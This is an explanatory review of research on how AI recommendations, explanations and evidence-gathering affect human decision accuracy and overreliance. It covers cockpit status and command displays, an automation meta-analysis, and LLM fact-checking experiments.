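# AI as recommender, explainer or data-gatherer: how the form of decision support affects human decisions

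## The three roles and how their effects are measured

AI decision support is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the final choice to them. Doctors use it to read scans, fact-checkers to assess claims, and pilots to deal with faults in flight. A system can recommend an answer, explain the reasons for an answer, or only gather the relevant evidence. Researchers have compared these forms of support since the 1990s, initially in cockpit displays and more recently in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They measure how often people decide correctly, how often they make an error by following the system, how long they take, and how confident they feel in the decision.

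In an invented example, a reviewer has to judge the claim that a city's new bridge cost more than twice its budget. A *recommendation* is AI output that gives an answer or action for the person to accept or reject. Here, it is the word "False". An *explanation* gives reasons, usually with a recommendation, such as "False. The council approved 40 million and the final account came to 62 million." In medicine, the reasons may be a heat map over a scan or a few similar past cases. In the *data-gathering role*, the system finds, selects or displays evidence without giving an answer. The reviewer sees a line from the council minutes (40 million), a line from the auditor's report (62 million) and a newspaper sentence that puts the combined cost of the bridge and its approach roads at 83 million. The reviewer then has to decide whether the roads count.

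*Option analysis* lies between explanation and data-gathering. The system sets out the case for "true" (83 million with the roads) and the case for "false" (62 million without them) without choosing between them. An explanation usually gives evidence for the machine's answer and against the alternatives, whereas option analysis gives evidence for and against every answer. Miller proposed this form as "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and illustrated it by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and then the reasons for it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it.

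Real systems mix the roles. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a fact-checking assistant whose output could be separated into search results, quotations selected as evidence, reasoning, judgments and a confidence score. They showed different subsets to different groups of raters, which is about the cleanest way to measure the effect of each part. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put a verdict and a certainty percentage on one screen, added a written explanation for some participants, and let everyone click to open two evidence documents. That display recommends, explains and supplies data at once, so attributing a result to one role requires a comparison group that lacks that role.

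### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. It describes four stages: information acquisition (finding the facts), information analysis (working out what they mean), decision selection (choosing an answer or action) and action implementation (carrying it out). At each stage, a machine can do anything from a little of the work to nearly all of it.

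The data-gathering role automates acquisition, and also some analysis once the system ranks or highlights what it found. Option analysis belongs to the analysis stage. A recommendation automates decision selection. An explanation presents analysis to support a decision the system has already selected. Software that published the reviewer's correction by itself would automate the last stage and would no longer be decision support in the sense used here.

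The boundaries between the roles depend on what the person has to decide. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. One aid diagnosed each fault, another added a list of repair actions, and the most automated aid carried out the repair once the operator had confirmed it. Manzey and colleagues class the diagnosis as information analysis, since the operator still had to plan the repair. The same diagnosis would be a recommendation to someone whose whole job is to diagnose. The older experiments on status displays and command displays in aircraft depend on this distinction, so one has to ask what the person's own decision was before applying their results to fact-checking or medicine.

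### Counting errors in both directions

*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviours. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes them from trust, an attitude that people report in questionnaires. Trust and reliance can differ, for example when someone has to rely on a system they distrust.

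Two rates measure the behaviour. *Accuracy when the AI is right* is the share of cases with correct AI output where the person's final answer is also correct. The *recovery rate* is the share of cases with wrong AI output where the person's final answer is correct. The counts below are invented and describe 100 true-or-false claims, 80 of which the AI judges correctly.

| Correct final answers (invented counts) | No AI help | Verdict with reasons | Passages only |
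|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 80 claims the AI has right | 60 | 76 | 64 |
| Of the 20 claims the AI has wrong | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Of all 100 claims | 72 | 78 | 78 |

The two designs tie in the bottom row, but accuracy when the AI is right is 95% with the verdict and 80% with the passages, while the recovery rate is 10% with the verdict and 70% with the passages. Reviewers who saw the verdict followed the system into 18 of its 20 errors, so they barely served as a check on it. Reviewers who saw only the passages misjudged 16 claims that the system had right. The tie also depends on the AI's accuracy, since the verdict would do better with a more accurate system and the passages would do better with a less accurate one.

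The reviewers in the right-hand column never saw a verdict, so they could not have rejected it. Jain and colleagues sort their items by the verdict the assistant generated, whether or not raters saw it, which is a sensible convention. "Underreliance" in the data-gathering role therefore means that the person saw the evidence but did not reach the correct answer, rather than that they disbelieved the assistant.

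In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers against a source document, either unaided or with the help of retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. Both aids lowered the *verification cost*, the time and effort a person needs to check whether an output is right, and neither harmed overall accuracy. Compared with the document alone, explanations increased reliance on the AI, and this was associated with poorer detection of its errors. Passages reduced reliance, and participants tended to rely on the AI too little.

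A combined score can also hide whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that they had become better at telling the two apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures how often a person follows the AI and how well the person distinguishes the cases.

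Measuring overreliance also does not reveal its cause. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three groups of operators: those who never fully check the aid's output, those who check but discount the contrary information they find, and those who look at the contrary information without taking it in. Making evidence easier to reach should help the first group, but it is much less clear that it helps the other two.

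### First answers and final answers

Many experiments ask for the person's own answer, then show the AI output, then ask again. The first answer, the AI output and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so each case has eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of final answers that were right among cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of final answers that were right among cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

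Suppose the reviewers in the middle column started with answers as accurate as the unaided group's, and changed an answer only to match the AI. On the 80 claims the AI got right, they were initially wrong on 20 and corrected 16, so their relative AI reliance was 80%. On the 20 claims the AI got wrong, they were initially right on 12 and kept the right answer on 2, so their relative self-reliance was 17%.

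The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI both start wrong and the person ends right. This matters for comparing roles because gathered evidence can correct an error that the person shares with the AI. In the table, if the passage readers also began with 12 right answers out of 20, at least two of their 14 final right answers were corrections of this kind. Relative self-reliance would leave them out, while the plain recovery rate includes them.

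Asking participants for a first answer may also change the behaviour being studied. Miller describes this as one of the "cognitive forcing" techniques that other researchers have used to reduce overreliance, with slight success. Raees and Papangelis found that participants gave a first answer in 20 of their 22 studies. Few everyday tools require one, so overreliance may be greater in ordinary use than in the published figures.

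The wording of the question also affects what a study measures. In Warren and colleagues' trial sessions, people asked to answer "true" or "false" often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the options to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research". This version measures willingness to rely on the system, and asking for more research is not an error in the way that a wrong verdict is.

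### The unaided group and the AI alone

A recovery rate means little unless we know how accurate people are without help. Jain and colleagues had unaided raters judge sentences on which the assistant was unsure. The raters were right on 61.5% of those the assistant got wrong. If an aided group recovered on only half of these, the aid would have lowered its accuracy on them by more than eleven points, even though the group might look healthily sceptical. Jain and colleagues therefore count a fall below the unaided level as overreliance.

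The unaided group has to work at the same time as the aided groups and have the same amount of practice. Between the first and last waves of the DeepMind experiments, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, as raters from the same pool gained experience. Comparing an aided group from the last wave with the unaided group from the first would therefore have overstated the aid's effect by up to 7.6 percentage points.

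The AI's score on its own is needed to test for *complementarity*, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the invented table, both designs beat the unaided reviewers by six claims but fall two short of the AI by itself, so neither achieves it. On accuracy alone, the organisation would do better to drop the reviewers. There may be good reasons to keep them, such as accountability, but the organisation would not know to consider the question if it compared the designs only with unaided people.

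The choice of test items can decide the result. On all 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind set, the AI scored 87.7%, while a majority vote of unaided people's answers scored 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Complementarity is easier to reach when people alone outperform the AI, according to a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues that Jain and colleagues cite.

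### Complexity and difficulty

*Task complexity* describes how many parts a task has, how they depend on one another and whether they change. *Task difficulty* is how hard the task is for the person doing it, usually measured by how accurately they do it without help. A task can be complex without being difficult, such as checking a thirty-line invoice, which a bookkeeper does with few mistakes. Giving the meaning of one word in an unfamiliar language is not complex, but most people get it wrong.

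The usual scheme for classifying task complexity comes from Robert Wood (1986). Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. Component complexity is the number and variety of steps and sources, coordinative complexity comes from dependencies between parts, and dynamic complexity arises when the world changes during the task. In the bridge example, checking two figures from two documents is simple. If the budget was revised three times and each revision covered different works, the check has more components and dependencies. If the final account is still open, the check also becomes dynamic.

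Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 articles on human-AI decision making and found that few had considered task complexity in their designs. In one experiment they cite, people and AI together did worse as the number of features in each case grew, but in another, varying complexity between two levels made no difference because participants learned as they went along. Salimzadeh and colleagues expect complexity to give people more reason to want help but also to make the AI's errors harder to find.

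Raees and Papangelis discuss "task difficulty" under the heading of complexity, and much of the literature is equally imprecise. But an experimenter who picks items that people often get wrong has varied difficulty and may not have varied complexity at all. An item's difficulty for people also doesn't determine how well the AI will do on it. On the DeepMind set, the AI's score was 27 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than on all sentences, while people's was about nine points lower.

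### Wrong verdicts, wrong reasons and bad evidence

If the approach roads do not count, the right answer about the bridge is "False", so "True" is a *wrong verdict*. The recovery rate is based on this kind of error.

A system can also give a *wrong reason for a right verdict*, as in "False. The budget was 62 million and the bridge came in below it." A reviewer who accepts this answer counts as correct on every measure so far, but may then print the false figure in the correction. Raees and Papangelis report that Morrison and colleagues extended Schemmer's ratios to cover such cases by recording the correctness of the explanation separately from that of the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns personal and moral advice, cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion scrutinized its reasoning less. If that holds for factual questions too, readers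 will be most likely to miss bad reasons when they already agree with the answer.

*Missing or false evidence* is a separate problem. The search may fail to find the auditor's report, or it may return an old press release with an outdated estimate. The reader can then be misled even if every word on the screen is copied accurately from its source. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that quotations came verbatim from the web page, but still warned raters that the evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Removing the verdict and the reasons protects the reader from errors in them, but the reader still won't see a document that the search failed to find.

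Conversely, an assistant can quote the right passages and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues sorted their items only by whether the final verdict was correct. They name this as a limitation, because an item that counts as an AI error may contain good evidence. A high recovery rate among people who saw only the evidence could then be due to sound passages as much as to careful reading. An experiment on how people cope with bad passages also has to sort its items by the quality of the evidence.

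## Status displays and command displays in aviation and military control

Designers of cockpits and military command posts had to choose between showing evidence and recommending an answer long before language models existed. A *status display* shows the condition of the aircraft or the battlefield and leaves the response to the operator. A *command display* recommends a response. Status displays are closer to the data-gathering role, although several aids that researchers classified as status displays also interpreted the data.

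Crocoll and Coury published an early direct comparison, *Status or Recommendation*, in 1990. Their participants identified aircraft with the help of a status cue, a recommendation or both. When the aid was unreliable, the groups that saw a recommendation did markedly worse than the group that saw only the status cue. A lack of information cannot explain the result for the group that saw both, because its members had the same kind of cue as the status-only group.

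### Pilots in icing conditions

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the same question with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine with a status display and nine with a command display, in 20 simulated approaches during which ice built up. The displays drew on a "smart icing system". Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that such a system uses the whole aircraft as the ice sensor and measures in real time how ice is affecting performance and control.

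Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane require different responses from the pilot. The status display identified the type of icing, and the command display also showed how to respond. Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot knew the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. In a separate paper, Manzey and colleagues attribute the worse performance mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

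Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work such as space flight, medicine and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their groups were small, and inaccurate status displays still did harm, though less than inaccurate command displays. A pilot who wrongly believes that the ice is on the tail will choose the wrong response even if no display recommends it.

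### Degrees of decision support in a command task

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) examines a kind of task in which speed is especially important. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) explains that the military wants decision aids because they shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it.

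Rovira and colleagues compared four aids at different levels of reliability. One supplied information, and the other three gave increasing support for the decision itself, up to a specific recommendation of the best option. All four improved performance when they were accurate. When the advice was wrong, people made less accurate decisions than those working without support, and the drop was largest with the specific recommendation. This adds to the icing result by suggesting that the harm from wrong advice grows with how much of the decision the aid takes over.

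### How a wrong command gets past the operator

The usual explanation is that an operator can act on a command without looking at the raw data, so a wrong command goes unchecked. An operator with a status display has to combine it with other information to reach a decision, and may notice in the process that something does not fit. Onnasch and colleagues, in their 2014 meta-analysis of automation experiments, add that choosing an action oneself helps maintain *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. They compare this to the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

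The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues provides a partial test, because its software recorded every reading the participants opened. The researchers assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. One group worked unaided, and the other three each had a different aid: diagnosis alone, diagnosis with a list of repairs, or automatic repair. Gauges stayed hidden until participants clicked on them, and two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses. The researchers warned participants that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before giving its first wrong diagnosis.

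Of the 14 unaided students, 13 (93%) diagnosed that last fault correctly, compared with 24 of the 42 students with an aid (57%). The other 18 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Skipping the data can explain only some of these errors, because just seven of the 18 had left readings unopened. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

Participants who caught the error spent longer on the readings when they disagreed with the diagnosis, whereas those who missed it looked at each reading for about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these people looked at the readings without taking them in, much as drivers can miss something directly in front of them. They did not consider the experiment conclusive, and 11 people is a small number. But it suggests that an aid can make people pay less attention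 to the evidence even when they still routinely open it.

Participants also skipped checks when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones, which required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. For the complex faults, the group whose aid carried out the repair completed significantly fewer checks than the other two aided groups, so the extra effort reduced checking mainly in that group.

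The experiment also complicates the distinction between status and command. The share of participants who followed the wrong diagnosis was 42.9% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the list of repairs and 35.7% with automatic repair, and these differences were not significant. The four-stage model classes a diagnosis as information analysis, which falls on the supposedly safer status side. But the diagnosis alone misled about as many people as the more automated aids did, because all three aids gave the same kind of wrong answer. The risk therefore depends less on the aid's stage than on whether the aid has already made the judgement that the person would need to check.

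### What 18 experiments show about the trade-off

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work within a stage or also takes on later stages. The researchers tested whether more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther.

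Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from +1 for identical orders to –1 for opposite orders. Finally, they averaged the taus across experiments.

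| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +.51 |
| Main task, after automation breaks down | 9 | –.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | –.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | –.29 |

The benefit under routine conditions is the firmest of these results. The losses after a breakdown and in situation awareness were significant on one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the reduction in workload narrowly missed significance. Because the method uses ranks, a significant difference of two percentage points counts as much as one of forty. The averages therefore indicate the direction of the effects on performance but not their size.

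An experiment by Li and colleagues on a simulated robotic arm, later published as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, showed one of the sharpest trade-offs. It found the largest benefit to routine performance and the largest drop in workload of all the studies, but also the greatest loss of situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and they doubt simple rules such as "medium automation is best".

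#### Does the damage begin with the recommendation?

Onnasch and colleagues identified a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. Six of the experiments crossed it, including those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, Rovira and colleagues, and Manzey and colleagues. In these six, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to –.90. Although –.90 is a strong correlation, the individual results behind it are only weak evidence against recommendations.

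Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. The Manzey experiment had a correlation of –.82, and the one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) had a correlation of –1.

In the Manzey experiment, performance fell at a different step, between recommending a repair and carrying it out. When the aids were switched off, participants who had received only a diagnosis and those who had also received a list of repairs both controlled the system better than they had at the start. Only the group whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. Ranking the three aids by these results gives one tie and two pairs in which more automation went with worse performance. Kendall's tau, corrected for ties, is then –2/√(3 × 2), or –.82, which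 matches the figure that Onnasch and colleagues report. That figure therefore reflects the step from recommending a repair to carrying it out, since moving from a diagnosis to a recommendation had no measurable effect.

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also treats two kinds of failure separately. Its measure of performance after a breakdown covers cases where the aid stops working and the operator has to do the task by hand. When the aid keeps running but gives a wrong recommendation, the operator has to notice the mistake. The meta-analysis places errors of this kind under situation awareness, together with questionnaires and other tests of what operators knew. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues contribute to neither measure, so both averages leave out their results with wrong advice, which are the most relevant ones for decision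 support.

The meta-analysis supports a general trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown, but it adds very little evidence that recommendations are riskier than information. That claim depends mostly on the three direct comparisons. Their agreement gives the claim some support, but there are only three of them and the pilot groups were small.

#### The dispute over experienced operators

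Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predicted trade-off with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment was not a proper test and objected to aspects of its simulation, measures and results.

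In an earlier reply to fellow automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. That argument does not seem to justify ignoring the experiments, since Sarter and Schroeder's pilots were also experts in a realistic simulation and still followed wrong commands. But it is a good reason not to assume that a student's error rate in a laboratory applies to a control room.

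### When a command display is still worth having

A less automated display costs something on every occasion when the aid would have been right. Suppose that a command display is right in a share *p* of cases. Compared with a status display, it raises human accuracy by *B* points when it is right and lowers it by *C* points when it is wrong. The command display gives better accuracy overall if

*p* × *B* > (1 – *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

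If *B* is 5 points and *C* is 30, both invented values, the command display is better once the aid is right more than about 86% of the time. This threshold, at which the two forms of support give equal human accuracy, is the *crossover accuracy*. Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability sets the threshold at 100%, which accuracy alone justifies only if *B* is zero. Onnasch and colleagues gave the routine results of that experiment a correlation of +1, meaning that performance rose with every step in automation, so by their coding the command display did have an advantage when it was right. A designer might still prefer the status display if one wrong command could bring down an aircraft, but that judgment depends on the stakes as well as on accuracy.

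Time pressure is the other argument for commands. In a reconnaissance simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, operators had six seconds to identify each target before it disappeared, too little time to do much with even a well-organised display of evidence. They also had to direct a ground vehicle, answer radio messages and watch a map for changes. Software that recognised the targets helped them notice more changes on the map, improved their situation awareness and reduced their workload, compared with doing everything by hand. The improvement in awareness is contrary to the average effect in the meta-analysis, probably because the software took over one of four tasks and left people with more attention for the rest. Operators noticed even more changes, and their workload fell further, when the software switched on only for those who were missing too many changes.

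The time an aid saves depends on which part of the work it does. In the Manzey experiment, participants took 28.3 seconds to identify a fault when the aid gave only a diagnosis and 28.5 seconds when it also listed the repairs. The time fell to 20.9 seconds only when the aid carried out the repair. The diagnosis was the same in all three conditions, so the last group was accepting it sooner, and part of the time saved was time the other groups had spent checking.

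An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, using nearly the same task, had the opposite result. Their most automated aid waited for a fixed period in which the operator could veto the repair, so confirming quickly saved no time. People with this aid spent more time checking diagnoses than people with a less automated one, and performed better after the aid failed completely. Manzey and colleagues point out that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. But a fixed delay is easy to add, and it removes one incentive to accept a recommendation without checking it.

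#### Adding context to a recommendation

A designer can also keep the recommendation and show people when to doubt it. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants redirected surveillance and reconnaissance assets by hand, with an automated recommendation, or with a recommendation and a display showing the current state of the factors that affected its reliability. The recommendations were right 80% of the time. When they were right, participants achieved better surveillance coverage than by hand. When they were wrong, performance suffered, but the contextual display recovered some of the loss.

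This seems to conflict with Crocoll and Coury, whose participants did worse with a recommendation even when they also had the status cue. The reason may be that a status cue gives people evidence about the aircraft, which they can ignore once they have an answer, while the kind of context used in the surveillance experiment helps them judge whether to trust the answer in a particular case. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The surveillance experiment also had no group with information alone, so it cannot show whether a recommendation with context is as safe as no recommendation.

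### Applying the results to present AI systems

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, applies this research to AI. The committee expects AI to be most useful, and least likely to make people lose track of events, when it helps them understand a situation, particularly by integrating large and varied sets of data. It accepts that recommendations may help if people can easily see the basis for them, but warns that they may bias the decision even then. These are reasonable extrapolations from older automation, and the committee does not present them as results of experiments on current AI systems.

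Some of the findings concern human attention and should carry over fairly well to language models. People can open the right evidence and fail to take it in once they have an answer. They are also less careful with an aid that has never failed them. In earlier experiments with the life-support task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had not seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept diagnoses without proper checking. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that experience of failures had a stronger effect than experience of a reliable aid. Showing new users of a language model some real errors is therefore a sensible precaution.

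The error rates do not carry over from Manzey's study to the fact-checking assistant built by Jain and colleagues. Manzey's participants trained for several hours on a system with nine possible faults, and met one wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. The fact-checking assistant was wrong on about one sentence in eight, on subjects no training session could cover. Its users had more opportunities to learn that it makes mistakes, but they had no short list of faults to check against.

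The biggest difference between these aids and an AI assistant is where the user's evidence comes from. Pilots could feel the aircraft, and the life-support operators had gauges that worked independently of the aid, so both still had evidence against a wrong diagnosis. An AI assistant that searches the web often selects the evidence as well as drawing the conclusion, so the user may never see evidence that contradicts it.

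## Fact-checking with search results, explanations or verdicts

Jain and colleagues showed different raters different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output. Their experiment comes closer than any other to testing data-gathering, explanation and recommendation on the same task.

### The task and the ten groups

The raters judged single sentences taken from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They could do their own research online, with or without the assistant. The researchers reduced each rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate" and compared it with the majority view of three people trained in fact-checking.

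The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, trained on fact-checks written by people. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they meant for each claim, and gave a verdict. One example in the paper is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. According to the quotations, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. In its explanation, the assistant compares the two numbers, and its verdict is "Accurate". Raters who see only the quotations have to make the comparison themselves.

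For the main experiment, the researchers recruited ten separate groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The groups averaged 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts, which is a form of option analysis.

The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group.

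| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
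| Verdict alone | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | about 45%, lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84%, higher | lower |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% figure is calculated from the group's overall accuracy, its 86% accuracy when the AI was right, and the AI's own accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences.

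Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on nearly 40% of these sentences, the losses cancelled most of the gains. These raters also had evidence, since the quotations were on their screens. Crocoll and Coury's participants were in a similar position when they saw a status cue alongside a recommendation.

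Jain and colleagues conclude that explanations, confidence scores and labels lead to overreliance, but the results in their table are narrower. Raters' accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell significantly only when they saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score. Neither reasoning without a verdict nor a verdict alone significantly reduced accuracy on these items, but at least one of these comparisons came close to significance, so the experiment cannot show that a verdict alone is safe.

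### How certain the differences are

The improvement from quotations has a p-value of .023, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if quotations had no effect. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group and report no correction for multiple comparisons. A common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons. The result would not meet the corrected threshold of about .006.

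The evidence that one form of help improves accuracy more than another is even weaker. Accuracy was 73.3% with quotations and 69.8% with quotations, reasoning and a verdict, but this difference was not significant. The difference between quotations and plain search results was not significant either. The evidence for overreliance is much stronger, with a p-value below .001 for both groups that saw the reasoning and the verdict.

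The same overreliance appeared in a further test, in which different raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict again lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong (p < .001), but seeing the quotations did not. Overall accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without help, not a significant difference. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that paying people for accuracy reduced overreliance.

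Every form of help slowed raters down. Search results alone took the longest, probably because they contained the most text. The quotations also took longer than some other forms of help.

### The earlier comparison of passages and explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already compared evidence with explanations, using the much weaker model then behind ChatGPT. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, using facts from Wikipedia. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons".

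One group saw only the claim, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system had found in Wikipedia. The paragraphs averaged 188 words each, so there was far more to read than in the DeepMind quotations. They contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. A third group saw a short explanation that ChatGPT based on the same paragraphs. It included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

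Overall accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. People were much faster with the explanation, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages.

When the explanation was right, people who read it were correct 87% of the time, compared with 79% for passage readers and 61% for the unaided group. When it was wrong, explanation readers were correct 35% of the time, passage readers 54% and the unaided group 49%. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they did not notice the difference. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

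The groups were small, and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, but the 19-point difference between passages and explanations is still statistically significant in a standard two-sided test. The 14-point drop below the unaided group is less certain. Based on the means and standard deviations that Si and colleagues report, it is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that wrong explanations can only do harm.

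Si and colleagues also gave one group both the passages and the explanation, with citations linking each argument to its source. This significantly reduced overreliance compared with the explanation alone, but accuracy was not measurably better than with the passages alone. Their final group saw arguments for both answers, another case of option analysis.

Two experiments from 2024 add to the evidence that a model's fact-checks can mislead. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024, *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*) asked crowd workers to judge statements with and without a model's labels and explanations. Wrong labels misled the workers, but they reported less confidence when relying on the model led to a mistake, so they may have had some doubts that they did not act on. In a preregistered experiment with political news, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024,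 *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*) found that a model's fact-checks can make people worse at judging which headlines are true.

### Total accuracy or a different pattern of errors?

The results of the two main experiments appear to conflict on whether evidence alone is better than a verdict with reasons. Evidence alone was 3.5 points ahead in the DeepMind experiment and one point behind in the earlier one. Most of the conflict disappears when the results are split by whether the AI was right.

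| | Jain and colleagues | Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: evidence alone | 79.3% | 79% |
| AI right: verdict with reasons | 86% | 87% |
| AI wrong: evidence alone | 64.0% | 54% |
| AI wrong: verdict with reasons | about 45% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the AI itself | 60.5% | 78% |

In both experiments, the verdict with reasons added seven or eight points when the AI was right and took away about 19 when it was wrong. The gains and losses would therefore cancel out if the AI were right roughly 74% of the time for the DeepMind raters, or 19 / (6.7 + 19), and roughly 70% for the earlier crowd workers, or 19 / (8 + 19). The AI's accuracy was below that level for the DeepMind raters and above it for the crowd workers, which is why the verdict with reasons lowered the overall result for the raters and raised it for the crowd workers. These percentages are rough because the samples were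 small.

Showing evidence alone therefore consistently improves the pattern of errors, but whether it also raises total accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. The DeepMind assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so showing its verdict would probably have worked better in a test on randomly selected sentences. Jain and colleagues did find that some other forms of help were better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

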